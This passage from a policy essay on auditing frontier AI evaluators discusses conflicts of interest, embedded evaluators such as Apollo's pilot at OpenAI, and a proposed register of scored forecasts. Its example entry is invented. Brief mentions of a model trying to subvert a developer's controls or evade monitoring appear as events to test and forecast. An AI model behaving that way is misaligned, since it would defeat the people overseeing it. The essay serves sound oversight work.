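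Better disclosure would not remove the conflicts of interest. In Gujarat, everyone already knew that plants chose and paid their auditors and distrusted the reports, but the auditors kept writing them. Disclosure helps most when readers can refuse to rely on a conflicted assessor, but there are so few testers of frontier models that readers often have no alternative.

### Embedded evaluators

Apollo Research wants embedded evaluators to have earlier and deeper access, and to examine specific claims and report on them publicly. In its four-month pilot at OpenAI, one such claim might be that the company would notice if a model tried to subvert its controls. The evaluators could try to disprove this, and readers would learn more from that than from a general statement about safety.

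Embedding evaluators at an AI developer relieves time pressure, which no change in payment can do. A team with four months can investigate strange results, read training records and repeat a test that went wrong. METR had only about ten days with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its preliminary report.

But the team also spends those months among the people it is judging. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't remain impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. An evaluator may come to share the staff's assumptions, or want a job at the company. OpenAI can also see what Apollo writes before deciding whether to invite it back. The credit-rating evidence supports both sides, since closer ties may have made ratings both more generous and better informed.

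Two additions would make the arrangement safer. A developer could commit to keeping its assessor for a fixed term, perhaps two years, and not end it early because of an unwelcome finding. In Gujarat, plants under the new system couldn't dismiss their auditors. A second team could repeat a random sample of the first team's work. OpenAI already has four outside assessors, so it could ask two of them to examine the same claim separately and publish both answers.

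### A public register of forecasts

None of these changes would show which assessors are usually right. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public analysis of auditors' quality. We suggest that this analysis include a register of dated forecasts. Whenever an assessor published an assessment of a frontier model, it would also file answers to standard questions about what will happen next. Here is an example entry with invented details:

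| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Assessor and date | Tester A, 10 January 2027 |
| Payment | A flat fee from Developer B |
| Access | Three weeks with the final model, without its usual refusals |
| Other products | Software that monitors AI agents |
| Event | By 31 December 2027, a model that anyone can download will complete a named simulated network attack in at least three of ten attempts |
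| Probability | 35% |
| Conditions | None |
| Who settles it | A government institute, or a named university laboratory if the institute runs no test |
| Baseline | 20%, from a panel of outside forecasters on the same day |
| Result | Blank until January 2028 |

If the event happened, Tester A would get a Brier score of 0.42 and the panel would get 0.64, so the tester would have done better. If it didn't happen, the tester would get 0.12 and the panel 0.04. One result would prove very little, but Apollo's list of findings has sixteen entries over about two years, and ten questions for each entry would have produced 160 forecasts. That is enough to begin checking calibration, although forecasts about similar models tend to be right or wrong together.

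The rules of a forecast register matter more than its format. Every assessor should answer the same core questions, so that none can choose only easy ones. Nobody should be able to edit or delete a forecast, and someone other than the assessor should grade it. An assessor that clears a model should also give the probability of a defined serious incident involving that model within a year. If a forecast would reveal confidential evidence, the register could keep it sealed until a stated date.

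A register would discourage assessors from habitually exaggerating threats to sell protection or habitually reassuring their clients, because either habit would lead to poor scores. Buyers could eventually use the scores to tell strict assessors from lenient ones, which they can't do with a certificate.

The most serious objection is that catastrophes are too rare to use for scoring forecasts. The register would have to rely on smaller events that might come first, such as a model passing a dangerous test or evading a developer's monitoring, and an assessor could predict those well and still miss a catastrophe. Developers might also avoid assessors who file alarming probabilities, at least until the outcomes were known. A regulator could prevent that by refusing to accept assessments from firms that don't take part, and a large buyer could put the same condition in its contracts.
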